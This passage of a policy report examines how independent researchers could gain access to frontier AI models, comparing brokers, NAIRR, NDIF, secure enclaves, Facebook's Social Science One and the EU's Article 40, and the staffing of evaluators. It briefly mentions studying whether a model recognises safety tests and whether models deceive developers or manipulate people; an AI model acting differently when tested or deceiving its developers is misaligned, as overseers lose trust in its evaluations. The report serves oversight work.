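Harrington and Vermeulen's report for Mozilla proposes the most complete design, an independently mediated programme. Its staff would vet and select researchers, allocate subsidised API credits, and authorise access to models, data and internal documents. The report considers NAIRR, a government AI institute and an industry-funded organisation as possible hosts.

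An independent broker has been proposed in a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, which Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford suggested in 2022, a review board recommends research proposals to the developer, which can still approve, reject or defer them. The strong version would follow the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a platform can refuse a vetted researcher only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. No programme of either kind appears to have started for frontier models. The EU's Code of Practice, the nearest equivalent, leaves the selection to developers.

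None of these descriptions makes the broker responsible for hearing complaints, such as one from a researcher who received a different model version from the one the developer promised. A broker that had arranged the access would be a natural first place to take such a complaint, because it would know what each side had agreed to.

### What NAIRR offers

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much university research, launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot was based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the pilot continued. On 29 April 2026, four senators reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR in law (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability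 for Americans*, 2026). A House version had passed the full committee by late June (House Science Committee, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act*, 2026). Unless Congress passes one of these bills, NAIRR's future depends on NSF's decisions and budget.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that NSF is making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure. On 1 September the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would run NAIRR's new operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, under a five-year, $35 million award. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) lists the operations center's duties, which include coordinating the organisations that supply resources, running a national portal, training users and setting up a forum for their feedback. The center's staff will therefore do much of a broker's administrative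 work.

NAIRR is a partnership, and most of the resources it distributes belong to other organizations. Lockwood lists 13 federal members, including NIST, the parent agency of the American AI testing center. NSF reports more than 25 private partners and over 800 research projects since the launch.

Open datasets and open models are available through the portal, but researchers must apply for computing time and for API access to certain models, according to NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* brochure. The University of California, Riverside's guide for its own staff, UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, describes two routes:

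- A startup project lasts up to three months. Applicants write about a page and wait roughly two weeks.
- A full research project typically lasts 12 months. Applicants write five to ten pages, which go through peer review in monthly or quarterly cycles.

Both routes are open to people who want to study AI models as well as to those who want to use them. Slides reproduced in Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) list benchmarking existing models for "capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of a suitable project. But Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* lists priorities such as cancer treatment, agriculture and manufacturing, and says that projects in other areas "may secondarily be considered". A study of deception in chatbots might have to compete with cancer research for the same resources.

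NAIRR offers closed frontier models, but in much the same form as paying customers get. At the launch, OpenAI set aside up to $250,000 of its donation for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions, according to FedScoop's *NSF launches NAIRR pilot*. Microsoft offered $20 million in computing credits, along with access to OpenAI's models on its cloud. Anthropic's credits, which excluded research on Claude itself, went to ten researchers working on climate change. The published descriptions of these offers mention no unreleased models and no access to a closed model's internals.

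Donors can also stop giving. Nvidia's launch contribution included $24 million of computing on its DGX platform, but the Texas Tech slides from September 2025 list Nvidia's DGX Cloud as "On Pause", along with Amazon's and Google's clouds. The donated supply may have run out, but whatever the reason, a researcher planning a three-year study couldn't rely on it.

### A working laboratory for open models

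The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) comes closer to what interpretability researchers need. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, proposed it in 2023 as a "National Deep Inference Facility", and NSF later funded it. The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most university laboratories have, so NDIF runs the models on shared machines and lets researchers work with them remotely.

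A researcher uses a free code library called NNsight to write a short program that specifies which activations to read or change while the model processes a prompt. NNsight sends these instructions to NDIF's servers, which carry them out inside the model and return the values the researcher asked to keep. Several researchers can share one running copy of a model, so they don't each have to pay for their own.

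NDIF needs a model's weights on its own servers, so it serves open-weight models, which it can download without negotiating with anyone. It also doesn't have to keep those weights secret from its users. For researchers to study a closed model in the same way, the developer would have to either send the weights to a university-run facility, which risks theft, or run similar software on its own machines. The second option is more plausible, but the developer would have to agree to it and restrict what researchers could extract.

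Other facilities offer only the outputs of open models. The National Research Platform, another NSF-supported project, lets researchers send prompts to open-weight models without owning specialised chips, according to a guide from UW-Madison Data Science. This helps with costs but doesn't let researchers read the models' activations.

Academics do a lot of research on open models. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. But findings about an open model may not apply to a closed one trained differently, and researchers can find out only by testing the closed model.

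### Computing on a model that neither side hands over

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has proposed a way to run such tests without giving researchers the model. The developer provides a mock version of its system with mock data, which the researcher uses to write and debug the audit code. The developer then runs the submitted code on the real system, and the researcher downloads the results. Shevlane suggested a similar arrangement for interpretability tools.

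Suppose the four university researchers want to know whether they can tell from a model's activations that it has recognised a safety test. They plan to train a simple classifier on activations from ten layers while the model processes a million word fragments. If each layer produces 10,000 two-byte values per fragment, they would have to download 200 gigabytes of sensitive data (10 × 10,000 × 2 × 1,000,000 bytes). If they send the classifier's code to the developer instead, they may need only ten accuracy scores back, one for each layer.

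Small outputs are easier to check for leaks, although a dishonest researcher could still hide information in them. The method also has drawbacks for honest researchers. They can't browse the data, and they have to submit more code each time they want to follow up something odd. The developer reads the code, so it learns what they are testing for. Researchers also have to trust that the developer ran the code on the right model.

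A secure enclave can deal with some of this. It is a protected area of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted even from the machine's owner. Both sides can inspect the program in advance, and the chip then produces a signed record of which program ran. The researchers can keep their test questions secret from the developer, and the developer can keep its weights secret from them. The record doesn't show that customers use the same model, though. To help establish that, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of each model it releases, and the enclave could check the tested model against it. Someone would still have to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the model customers use.

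| Method | Who runs the model | What the researcher receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Developer | Answers to prompts | No view of the internals |
| NDIF | Public facility | Any internal values requested | Open-weight models only |
| Submitted code | Developer | Approved results | Slow to explore; developer sees the tests |
| Secure enclave | Either side or a third party | Results both sides agreed to in advance | Hard to set up for very large models |
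| On-site terminal | Developer | A view of the real system, under supervision | Travel, and control over notes |

Harrington and Vermeulen recommend special research access only for some questions. Researchers who want to know how safe a released product is should test the version everyone uses, because a company might connect the research interface to a slightly different model.

### A brokered request from application to publication

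With a broker, the four researchers would start with a single application. Under Liang's plan, they would describe their goals, the access they need and any related proposals, and include an ethics statement. The broker would check their identities and conflicts of interest and keep the results on file for their next application. A panel of outside scientists would judge whether the study was worth doing. One of the broker's engineers might point out that the team doesn't need to download activations, and narrow the request to running the team's code on ten layers.

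The request would then go to the developer, which would have a fixed number of days to answer. Under weak mediation, the developer could refuse for any reason, but the broker could require a written explanation and publish how often each company refused. Under strong mediation, the developer would have to show that one of the permitted grounds for refusal applied.

If the developer agreed, the team would sign a standard contract. They would debug their code on an open model at NDIF, then submit it through the broker, which would record the exact model version. After each run, the broker's staff would check the results for leaked information before releasing them. When the paper was ready, the developer would have 30 days to request cuts, and the broker would decide any disagreement. The published paper would state what access the team had and whether anything was missing.

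When the team negotiated alone, vetting, contract and set-up took eight weeks, and the work finished in week 16. If a broker could review the application in two weeks, as NAIRR reportedly does for startup projects, and technical set-up took another week, the team could start in week four and finish in week 11. But if the broker reviewed applications only once a quarter, the developer could release the model before anyone had read the team's application.

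### What still blocks researchers after an award

Lavinda calls the gap between winning access and getting a university's permission to use it the "authorization gap". She expected to find many hidden requirements for universities in the ten access programmes she studied, but both passes of her coding found only three across all ten. Far more often, the programmes did not explain what happened after the award. In eight or nine of them, depending on the pass, the public terms did not clearly show that award holders could begin the intended work without further action by their institution. Because these figures include unclear cases, and the two passes agreed on only half the programmes, these figures don't show that eight or nine programmes block anyone.

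NAIRR was one of the ten. According to both passes, its captured terms stated neither how long access lasted nor who was liable for its use. The Riverside guide gives typical durations, but a new applicant has to know to look there.

Lavinda asked her university what approval she needed for supervised students to use an AI workspace with public or unrestricted scientific information. In the documents she reviewed, she found no named decision-maker, criteria, deadline or route of appeal. The university still hadn't replied when she published. Even the 18 days she recorded would take up 5% of a one-year award, but 20% of a 90-day award and almost a third of the four researchers' eight weeks.

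Universities with lawyers and security staff who already handle AI contracts can probably approve an award faster, so researchers with equal awards may not get equal access. A broker could reduce the difference by agreeing terms with each university in advance and starting the award period only when the team can begin work. The university would still have to decide which data and students it allows. Lavinda cites the University of Maryland, which publishes the different ways its staff can get Claude, as evidence that institutions can at least explain how to get access.

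She also suggests that programmes measure how many award holders start, how long they take, and whether the work is still going after, say, 90 days. Counting awards alone would not show how many researchers are still waiting for a reply. NAIRR could adopt these measures soon, because NSF made the operations center responsible for establishing NAIRR's success metrics.

### Fair selection and the developer's right to refuse

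The best argument for a broker is that it has no product to protect. It can judge a proposal on its scientific merits, even if the likely result would embarrass a developer, and apply the same published criteria to everyone. Developers have selected researchers unevenly. Harrington and Vermeulen cite Longpre and colleagues, who found that researchers had a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped them get into its programmes. OpenAI acknowledged that the outside testers of GPT-4 were disproportionately English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain. A broker could also reserve places for small colleges and for subjects such as discrimination, which evaluators and security agencies tend to neglect.

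NAIRR would be only a partly neutral broker. It supports researchers based in the United States, and its new operations center is aligned with the White House's Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up scientific discovery with AI. It also needs the companies' donations. If its staff pressed Anthropic to allow research on Claude, Anthropic could withdraw its credits from the climate researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested spreading the job among several organisations, each with its own API key to share with researchers it trusts. Each organisation would be responsible for misuse by those researchers, and a researcher rejected by one could try another.

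Developers don't have to supply models to a broker, however fair it is. Harrington and Vermeulen reported in 2024 that even Britain's institute had failed to get access to some models before release, despite companies' earlier commitments. A university broker would have less influence than a government. Social Science One, an earlier broker for academic research on Facebook data, also depended on the company's cooperation.

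Supporters can reply that rival developers sometimes accept common terms from a neutral outside host. In 2023, a testing event at the DEF CON hacker conference brought together models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere and others. The 2,244 participants tested them on secure laptops, with high request limits and a technical exemption from the usual moderation. But the event was short and public and carried little risk for the companies, whereas a study of an unreleased model's internals could delay a launch.

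A stronger option is to give the broker legal backing. Harrington and Vermeulen thought legislation might be necessary because companies had been reluctant to cooperate even with the British institute. In the strong version of their proposal, a regulator would enforce access while an independent advisory body judged the scientific merit of the research. This would combine the regulator's power to demand access to a model with a selection process academics could trust, and it would give academics a right of access that current AI laws don't provide.

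A broker could also begin with access that developers already sell. When companies donate API credits, NAIRR could ask them to keep each model version available for the length of an award, allow research on the model itself, and promise not to suspend approved researchers for testing it. None of these terms requires a company to reveal its weights, so companies would find it hard to justify refusing them on security grounds.

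## Whether voluntary access terms hold without legal compulsion

A company that promises a broker stable model versions and no suspensions can change its mind later. Supporters of brokers, industry standards and evaluators' minimum terms think it usually won't, because breaking its promise would hurt its reputation and because it needs outsiders' reports. Supporters of regulation think such promises last only until they become burdensome. OpenAI's November agreements gave evaluators less than Sam Altman had pledged in September, but nobody yet knows whether the company will keep the terms it did sign. Social media companies, which have a longer record, have offered researchers access voluntarily, withdrawn some of it, and become subject to a European law that compels them to provide it.

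### The design of Social Science One

In April 2018 Facebook announced that it would share data with academics studying its effect on elections. It needed to repair its reputation because news had just broken that an academic had sold its users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One to run the scheme.

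*A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) describes a standoff in which companies would tell consultants everything but control what the consultants published, while outside academics could publish freely but saw very little. King and Persily's solution was to split the work between two groups of academics. A commission of senior scholars signed confidentiality agreements, learned what data Facebook held, and gave up the right to publish anything based on it. Other academics applied in an open competition for specific data and could publish without Facebook's approval. The commission made the final choice among proposals because it knew which topics would run into lawsuits or trade secrets.

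Eight foundations with very different politics, including the Hewlett and Charles Koch foundations, pooled their money so that none could steer the research. The Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit, handled the grants and helped with peer review. Social Science One negotiated one data agreement in advance for universities to sign.

Facebook chose the general topic, helped appoint the two chairs, and could stop a project that threatened privacy or its competitive position or risked litigation. King and Persily argued that no company would take part without such rights. In return, the commission had a duty to tell the public, without asking permission, if Facebook broke the agreement.

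The scheme had most of what people now propose for an AI access broker, including independent selection, outside funding and freedom to publish, but nobody could make Facebook hand over the data.

### Twenty months instead of two

Facebook's main promise was a dataset of web links shared on its platform, with figures on who had seen and clicked them. King and Persily expected it to take about two months. By August 2019 the programme had selected 83 scholars, but they had only part of the data they expected. According to *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019), the funders wrote that this made the approved research difficult and in some cases impossible. They recommended winding the project down if Facebook didn't deliver by 30 September.

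Facebook partly complied by providing an interim dataset. Social Science One described it as covering about 32 million links, with 544 million values, but it recorded only how often people had shared each link publicly, so researchers couldn't use it to find out who had read a false story. The funders decided not to extend their support, and the Hewlett Foundation announced that the original project would end at the end of the year. Withdrawing support was the only sanction the funders had, and it mostly hurt researchers. The SSRC softened the effect by promising to pay existing grants in full whether or not the data arrived.

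Social Science One then used its right to complain. Its co-chairs and European advisory committee said in a public statement that Facebook had not provided "anything approaching adequate data access" and that the interim dataset had extremely limited scientific value.

The full dataset came out in February 2020 and had more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links. Facebook's Nayak (2020) wrote in *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research* that 60 researchers at 30 universities would receive it. The public complaint may have helped, but Facebook had been working on the data for a long time by then.

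King and Persily, in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, blamed most of the delay on a disagreement about privacy law. Facebook sometimes argued that European data protection rules and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission barred researchers from analysing data on individuals, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but acknowledged that it was Facebook that had paid a $5 billion fine. The two sides settled on differential privacy, which adds random noise to the numbers and removes some values so that nobody can identify individuals. This made most findings less certain and some questions about small groups impossible to answer.

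Facebook did keep its promises about independence. According to King and Persily, it had no part in approving researchers and didn't review their papers before publication. The case is therefore a better example of a company whose lawyers, engineers and managers hadn't agreed on what it had promised than of one acting in bad faith. King and Persily, who had designed the voluntary model, ended up asking regulators to create safe harbors for research on social media data and even to require companies to share it.

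### The missing half of American users

In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, compared the dataset Facebook had given researchers with figures it had just published about its most popular posts. The two didn't match, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. Facebook had accidentally left out users with no detectable political leaning, roughly half of its users in the United States. Researchers had been using the data for about two years. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

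In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran their study with the corrected figures and reached the same main conclusion. Their estimate of the share of clicks in the dataset that went to fake news in December 2018 fell from 10% to 7%. Both estimates were far above the 2.5% they found in a separate, representative sample, mainly because the dataset covered only links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times.

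The mistake made Facebook look worse than it was, so it is hard to see a motive for it. But part of the commission's job was to vouch for the data, and an outsider found the problem because he happened to have a second source. An evaluator who receives the wrong version of an AI model may have nothing to compare it with. Good faith on both sides wouldn't help her, so the access terms need a way to check what the developer supplied.

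### Twitter and CrowdTangle

Other researchers relied on tools that the platforms offered more widely. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its research API in 2023. The following year, Facebook's parent company, Meta, closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). Social Science One had helped researchers get access to CrowdTangle, so the closure also ended part of the access that project had secured.

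Marsh and Seiling (2026) report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that the access X later offered to approved researchers was equivalent to a commercial tier costing $5,000 or more a month. Buying equivalent access would therefore cost at least $60,000 a year, which few doctoral students could afford.

These closures may be a better warning for academics who study AI than the Facebook delays, because a company can end a free service without breaking an agreement. If a developer's credit programme has no minimum duration or notice period, a change of owner or a bad year could end it halfway through a study.

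A British taskforce set up by the public programme Smart Data Research UK reported in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to accessing social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

### How Article 40 compels access

The EU's Digital Services Act is meant to make giving researchers access to data a legal duty rather than a voluntary choice. Its Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Under Article 40(12), in force since 2023, researchers apply directly to the company for data that anyone can see on its site, such as public posts. Under Article 40(4), open since late October 2025, they can request internal data, such as records of who saw a post or the results of experiments on the recommendation system. A regulator vets researchers who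 request internal data, so the company doesn't choose who studies it.

A request for internal data goes through five steps:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base or to the regulator at home. The home regulator can only give an opinion and pass the application on.
2. The regulator in the platform's country has 80 working days to decide. Applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure, show that they need it to study a "systemic risk" such as election interference, and promise to publish the results free of charge.
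3. If the applicant passes, the regulator sends the platform a "reasoned request" with a deadline.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, but only over missing data or a serious threat to security or confidentiality. The regulator has another 15 days to answer. The platform can also seek mediation or go to court.
5. The platform gives access, and the regulator can withdraw it if the researcher breaks the conditions.

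The detailed rules come from a delegated act that the European Commission adopted in 2025. Platforms must publish catalogues of their internal data so that researchers know what to request. The regulator decides how researchers may see the data, though a platform may suggest a method, such as access only on a secure server.

### Few applications and no approvals

Regulators have received far fewer data access requests than they expected. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervises 15 of the 25 designated services. In a survey it ran in September 2025, 103 researchers planned 602 applications in the first year, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next*. By 19 May 2026, regulators across the EU had received 49, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). People tend to overstate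 their plans in surveys, but a gap this large suggests that many found the application harder than they expected.

*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) records a conference talk given on 16 September by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS. She said that regulators had not yet approved any application, almost 11 months after the route opened, and that the data catalogues were superficial so far.

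Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe their team's request for TikTok data to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team was better prepared than most, since two members had taken part in a trial of the procedure. They applied on the day the portal opened and learned about 80 working days later that they had failed five of the seven conditions. They hadn't even proved that they worked at a university, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had treated the request like a grant application, but it was a legal procedure under Irish law. They advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

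The internal-data route hasn't really tested whether compulsion works. If no application had passed vetting by September, no platform had yet received an order to obey or resist. The difficulty so far has been vetting, and a voluntary broker with strict standards and a small staff would face it too.

### The decision against X

The older route, for public data, is a better test, because platforms have received requests and refused them. The Commission found that X accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first such decision under the Act. About €40 million of the fine was for failures on researcher access, according to *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026).

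The Commission's reasoning may matter more to researchers than the fine. The Commission treated a wait of more than two months as an unlawful delay and rejected X's attempts to make access conditional on payment or a location in the EU. It also held that eligible researchers may collect public data automatically without the platform's permission (netzpolitik.org's *Digital Services Act: Datenzugang ist kein Plattformprivileg, sondern ein Recht* (2026)).

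On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's revised remedies. X promised to state in its terms that eligible researchers may collect public data, to speed up its vetting, and to provide free API access in generous volumes. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, welcomed this but noted that the Commission had disclosed few details and that X might have acted only to avoid daily penalties. He thought researchers would have to keep applying to find out whether anything had changed.

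Researchers can also enforce the duty themselves, whereas those with complaints against Facebook in 2019 had no comparable option. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International access to public data until 30 June so that it could study risks before Hungary's election. The group had lost an earlier case against X over research on German elections because it sued too late. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, who support such lawsuits, emphasise that the ruling lets researchers sue where they are based.

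The law worked on X, but two years passed between the Commission's preliminary findings in July 2024 and X's accepted remedies. Even when a company cooperates, its data can be incomplete. Stravato Emes cites research in which platforms' research APIs missed about half of what Instagram showed users in its Explore feed and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée* reports that Victor Alamercery, who works on the Act at the Commission, acknowledged in November that researchers will have to check platforms' data against other sources. A legal duty wouldn't by itself have caught the error that Giglietto found.

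### How far the comparison carries to AI

Facebook's main stated reason for delay was its users' privacy. Most outside research on AI models doesn't raise that problem, because researchers write their own prompts and study the answers. AI developers therefore have less excuse than Facebook did to refuse ordinary access to a stable version of a released model. Privacy matters more when embedded evaluators want to read users' conversations, which is one reason METR's team at Anthropic doesn't see customer data.

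Deep access is riskier than sharing a table of Facebook link counts, because anyone with enough computing power can run a model from stolen weights. A model without its safeguards could also help someone do harm while the researcher is still using it. A law copied from Article 40 would presumably let developers object on security grounds, and they would have a good case in the situations where researchers most want compulsion. Levi and Rajala (2020), in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, thought King and Persily's trusted third party was reasonable for highly sensitive data on individuals but might not suit every kind. The same division seems sensible for AI, with careful vetting for access to a model's internals and a much simpler procedure for everything else.

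Delay is also a bigger problem for research on AI than for research on social media. Posts about the 2024 election will still be worth studying in 2027. A regulator has 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to vet an applicant, but the four researchers who want a model's activations need to start six weeks before its release. A right of access that took that long to use would be of little use before release, though it could still help people studying models already on the market.

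The difference from Facebook that most favors voluntary terms is that AI developers may need outside reports to reassure business customers, get insurance, or satisfy governments. Facebook could sell advertising whether or not academics thought well of it. A hospital choosing between two AI models might prefer the one a credible evaluator has tested. If enough buyers do the same, a developer that mistreats evaluators will lose sales.

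But some of that need comes from the law. The companies that signed the White House accord are looking for auditors because the government gave them a deadline, and large developers in Illinois will have to hire one from 2028. A developer may keep its terms with METR partly because it expects that a regulator would otherwise ask for something worse. Good behavior under these conditions wouldn't show that companies would behave well without them. Academics don't have even this leverage, so the Twitter closure is probably a fair guide to how far they can rely on voluntary access.

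The research group ARC pointed NTIA to the example of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which places a team inside every major bank in the city. A bank can't remove its team after a bad report, because the supervisors have legal authority to be there. Embedded AI evaluators lack that protection. But bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential, so this arrangement protects access much better than publication.

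Courts may also be more willing to support a regulator than companies expect. On 30 October 2026 a British court dismissed challenges by Meta, WhatsApp, X and TikTok to demands for information made by Ofcom, the communications regulator, according to Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026). The companies cited heavy costs but hadn't shown how much these particular demands added. However, Ofcom wanted the information for its own use, as the Commission can demand under the AI Act, and not for university researchers.

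Part of Article 40 may soon apply to AI. Bruns reports that the EU recently designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act, because the Act has no category for large AI services. Vetted researchers should therefore be able to request internal data on the risks ChatGPT poses in Europe. It is unclear whether "data" could include access to the model itself, and OpenAI would have strong reasons to argue that it doesn't.

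### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be what a developer does after an evaluator publishes something the developer dislikes. METR's November report that Anthropic was speeding up, which Anthropic let METR publish with heavy redactions, is an early case. If METR still has the same access and publication rights a year from now, supporters of voluntary terms will have an example of such terms holding. A report that a model isn't safe to release would be a harder test, because acting on it would cost the developer money.

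A few renewed contracts would be weak evidence that voluntary terms hold if evaluators had softened their reports to get them. Someone would have to compare how harsh the reports were with what happened to the evaluators afterwards, including those who left. Developers can have ordinary reasons for not renewing, such as cost or a change of subject, so access contracts should require them to publish the reason and let the evaluator reply. For academics, the equivalent evidence is whether a developer suspends or stops funding a researcher who embarrasses it.

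Supporters of regulation also have to show that Article 40(4) can produce an order that a platform obeys, and data good enough for published research. Facebook took twenty months to deliver its main dataset voluntarily, so the legal route will have been slower if no vetted researcher has usable internal data by the end of June 2027.

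## How the candidate bodies compare in capacity

Somebody has to check who the researchers are, arrange their access and confirm that the developer supplied the right model, whether access comes through a contract or a law. The candidates for this work are far smaller than the AI developers. Leading developers employ thousands of people, while METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). Kevin Werbach, who runs an AI accountability program at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CNBC that the evaluation field is "not robust enough right now."

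### Staff, money and output

AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the annual budget of the American government institute, CAISSI, at $10 million and that of its British counterpart at roughly $80 million. If we assume that one specialist costs $400,000 a year including overheads, CAISSI's budget would pay for 25 specialists and leave nothing for computing.

CAISI may also be losing experienced managers. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials. The centre's funding could increase. OpenAI has asked policymakers to raise it, and a House committee advanced a bill in June that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But Congress would still have to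 pass the bill and then appropriate the money.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of any candidate, but Founders Pledge, which directs donations to charities, says the office lacks the capacity to enforce the safety standards it is responsible for. Founders Pledge was raising money for nonprofits that help the office, so it had an interest in making this claim, but its grants show that the office relies on outsiders for some technical work. One grant gave the research nonprofit FAR.AI $500,000, partly to develop tests for a consortium working with the office. The tests check whether models manipulate people.

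METR helps the AI Office under a paid contract, according to its staff page. The same page lists the UK institute as a partner and donor. The candidates therefore draw partly on the same people, so adding up their staff would overstate how much work they could do at once.

The table gathers the main figures. A dash marks one that these sources don't give.

| Candidate | Staff | Money | Output | Source |
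|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | — | More than $10 million committed to a research fund by October 2023; annual budget — | Joint papers and information sharing | Reuters; the Forum |
| METR | At least 25 technical and 7 operations staff, November 2026 | $13.6 million in contributions in 2024; about $71 million in commitments over six months to August 2026 | One report covering four developers' internal models, plus smaller reviews, March to June 2026 | METR; CNBC |
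| Apollo Research | Six at OpenAI, November 2026; total — | — | Four questions in four months, planned | Apollo |
| Vals AI | About 30, October 2026 | $40 million funding round, August 2026 | Benchmarks for particular industries | CNBC |
| UK AI Security Institute | — | About $80 million a year, November 2026 | 30 models assessed, 2023 to 2025 | AP; Hurel and colleagues |
| CAISSI | — | $10 million a year, November 2026 | Guidance and tests, but no longer reports on particular systems | AP |
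| EU AI Office | — | — | No announced model evaluation under Article 92 by early December 2026 | European Commission |
| NAIRR | — | $35 million over five years for its operations center, September 2026; total budget — | More than 800 projects since January 2024 | Bruch; NSF |

The output figures measure different things. The UK institute has assessed 30 models, about ten a year, but some of the assessments were short. NAIRR's 800 projects mostly needed computing time or ordinary model access. The $7 million a year for NAIRR's operations center covers running the scheme but not the resources it provides.

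Waiting times are just as hard to compare. Approval for a small NAIRR project takes roughly two weeks. The closest figures for embedded evaluation are the times from promise to announced agreements, which were 33 days for Anthropic and 65 for OpenAI. Evaluators may wait longer to start work. For instance, Transluce published its agreement on 13 November, but its staff were not due on site until early December.

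Embedded evaluators don't have to build secure facilities, because they work on the developer's premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure on-site environment among its protocols. Evaluators still have to protect whatever they keep elsewhere. METR (2026) brought in security consultants to investigate the two incidents it disclosed in August. A university group with a single project might struggle to afford such consultants.

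### Evaluator funding in 2026

METR's $71 million is more than five times its total contributions for 2024. It is also far more than METR was looking for in November 2025, when it said each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million altogether.

But commitments aren't the same as annual income. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors, more than METR's total contributions that year. The money presumably arrived over a longer period, and the $71 million may too. METR has started to hire with its new support. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that by June METR had hired researchers from leading doctoral programmes, moved some contractors into full-time jobs and recruited an experienced chief operating officer.

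Vals AI, a for-profit startup, has grown faster relative to its size. Inc. Russia reported in September that the company had grown from eight to 25 employees in less than a year and planned to hire 10 to 15 more. By October it had about 30. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led its $40 million funding round.

Vals keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on the answers, and it charges the developers for testing. It mainly tests models on law, finance and software development, but it also tests for cybersecurity and biological risks. These tests require little more than the ability to send prompts, so as Vals grows, it adds more capacity for black-box testing than for reading a company's training records. Whether payment from developers biases the results is a question of legitimacy rather than capacity.

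The wider pool of contractors includes Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients (Curi 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and omit things like how often a model writes insecure code. A large contractor could supply staff quickly, but the staff might need training to investigate whether a model deceives its developer.

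### How many embedded evaluators would be needed?

Suppose each major developer hosted a six-person team all year. Six is the size of METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI. The calculation needs five more assumptions:

- There are six major developers, the ones that NPR lists as signing the White House accord. This may be generous, since Nvidia is better known for chips than for frontier models.
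- Each developer hosts one team, though OpenAI has already agreed to host four organisations.
- Nobody works at two developers in the same year, which helps keep rivals' secrets apart.
- Each evaluator spends 75% of the working year on site. The rest goes on holidays, training and work at the evaluator's own office.
- The world has 100 specialists outside the developers and governments who could do this work. That would be METR's 25 named technical staff plus three more groups of the same size.

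Six teams of six make 36 posts. Keeping them filled takes 48 people (36 ÷ 0.75), or 48% of the assumed specialists. METR couldn't fill them alone, because it has fewer than 36 named technical staff.

The next table varies the team size and the number of developers. The three-developer case would include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the ten-developer case would include the accord's signatories plus Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. The assumed pool is 100 people, so each figure is also a percentage of the pool.

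| Team size | 3 developers | 6 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people | 12 | 24 | 40 |
| 6 people | 24 | 48 | 80 |
| 12 people | 48 | 96 | 160 |

The weakest assumption is the number of qualified people. If there are only 50, the basic case needs 96% of them, and if there are 200, it needs 24%. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would reduce the number available. Under the European Commission's rule on recent contracts, someone who worked at Anthropic this year might be unable to work for the Commission next year.

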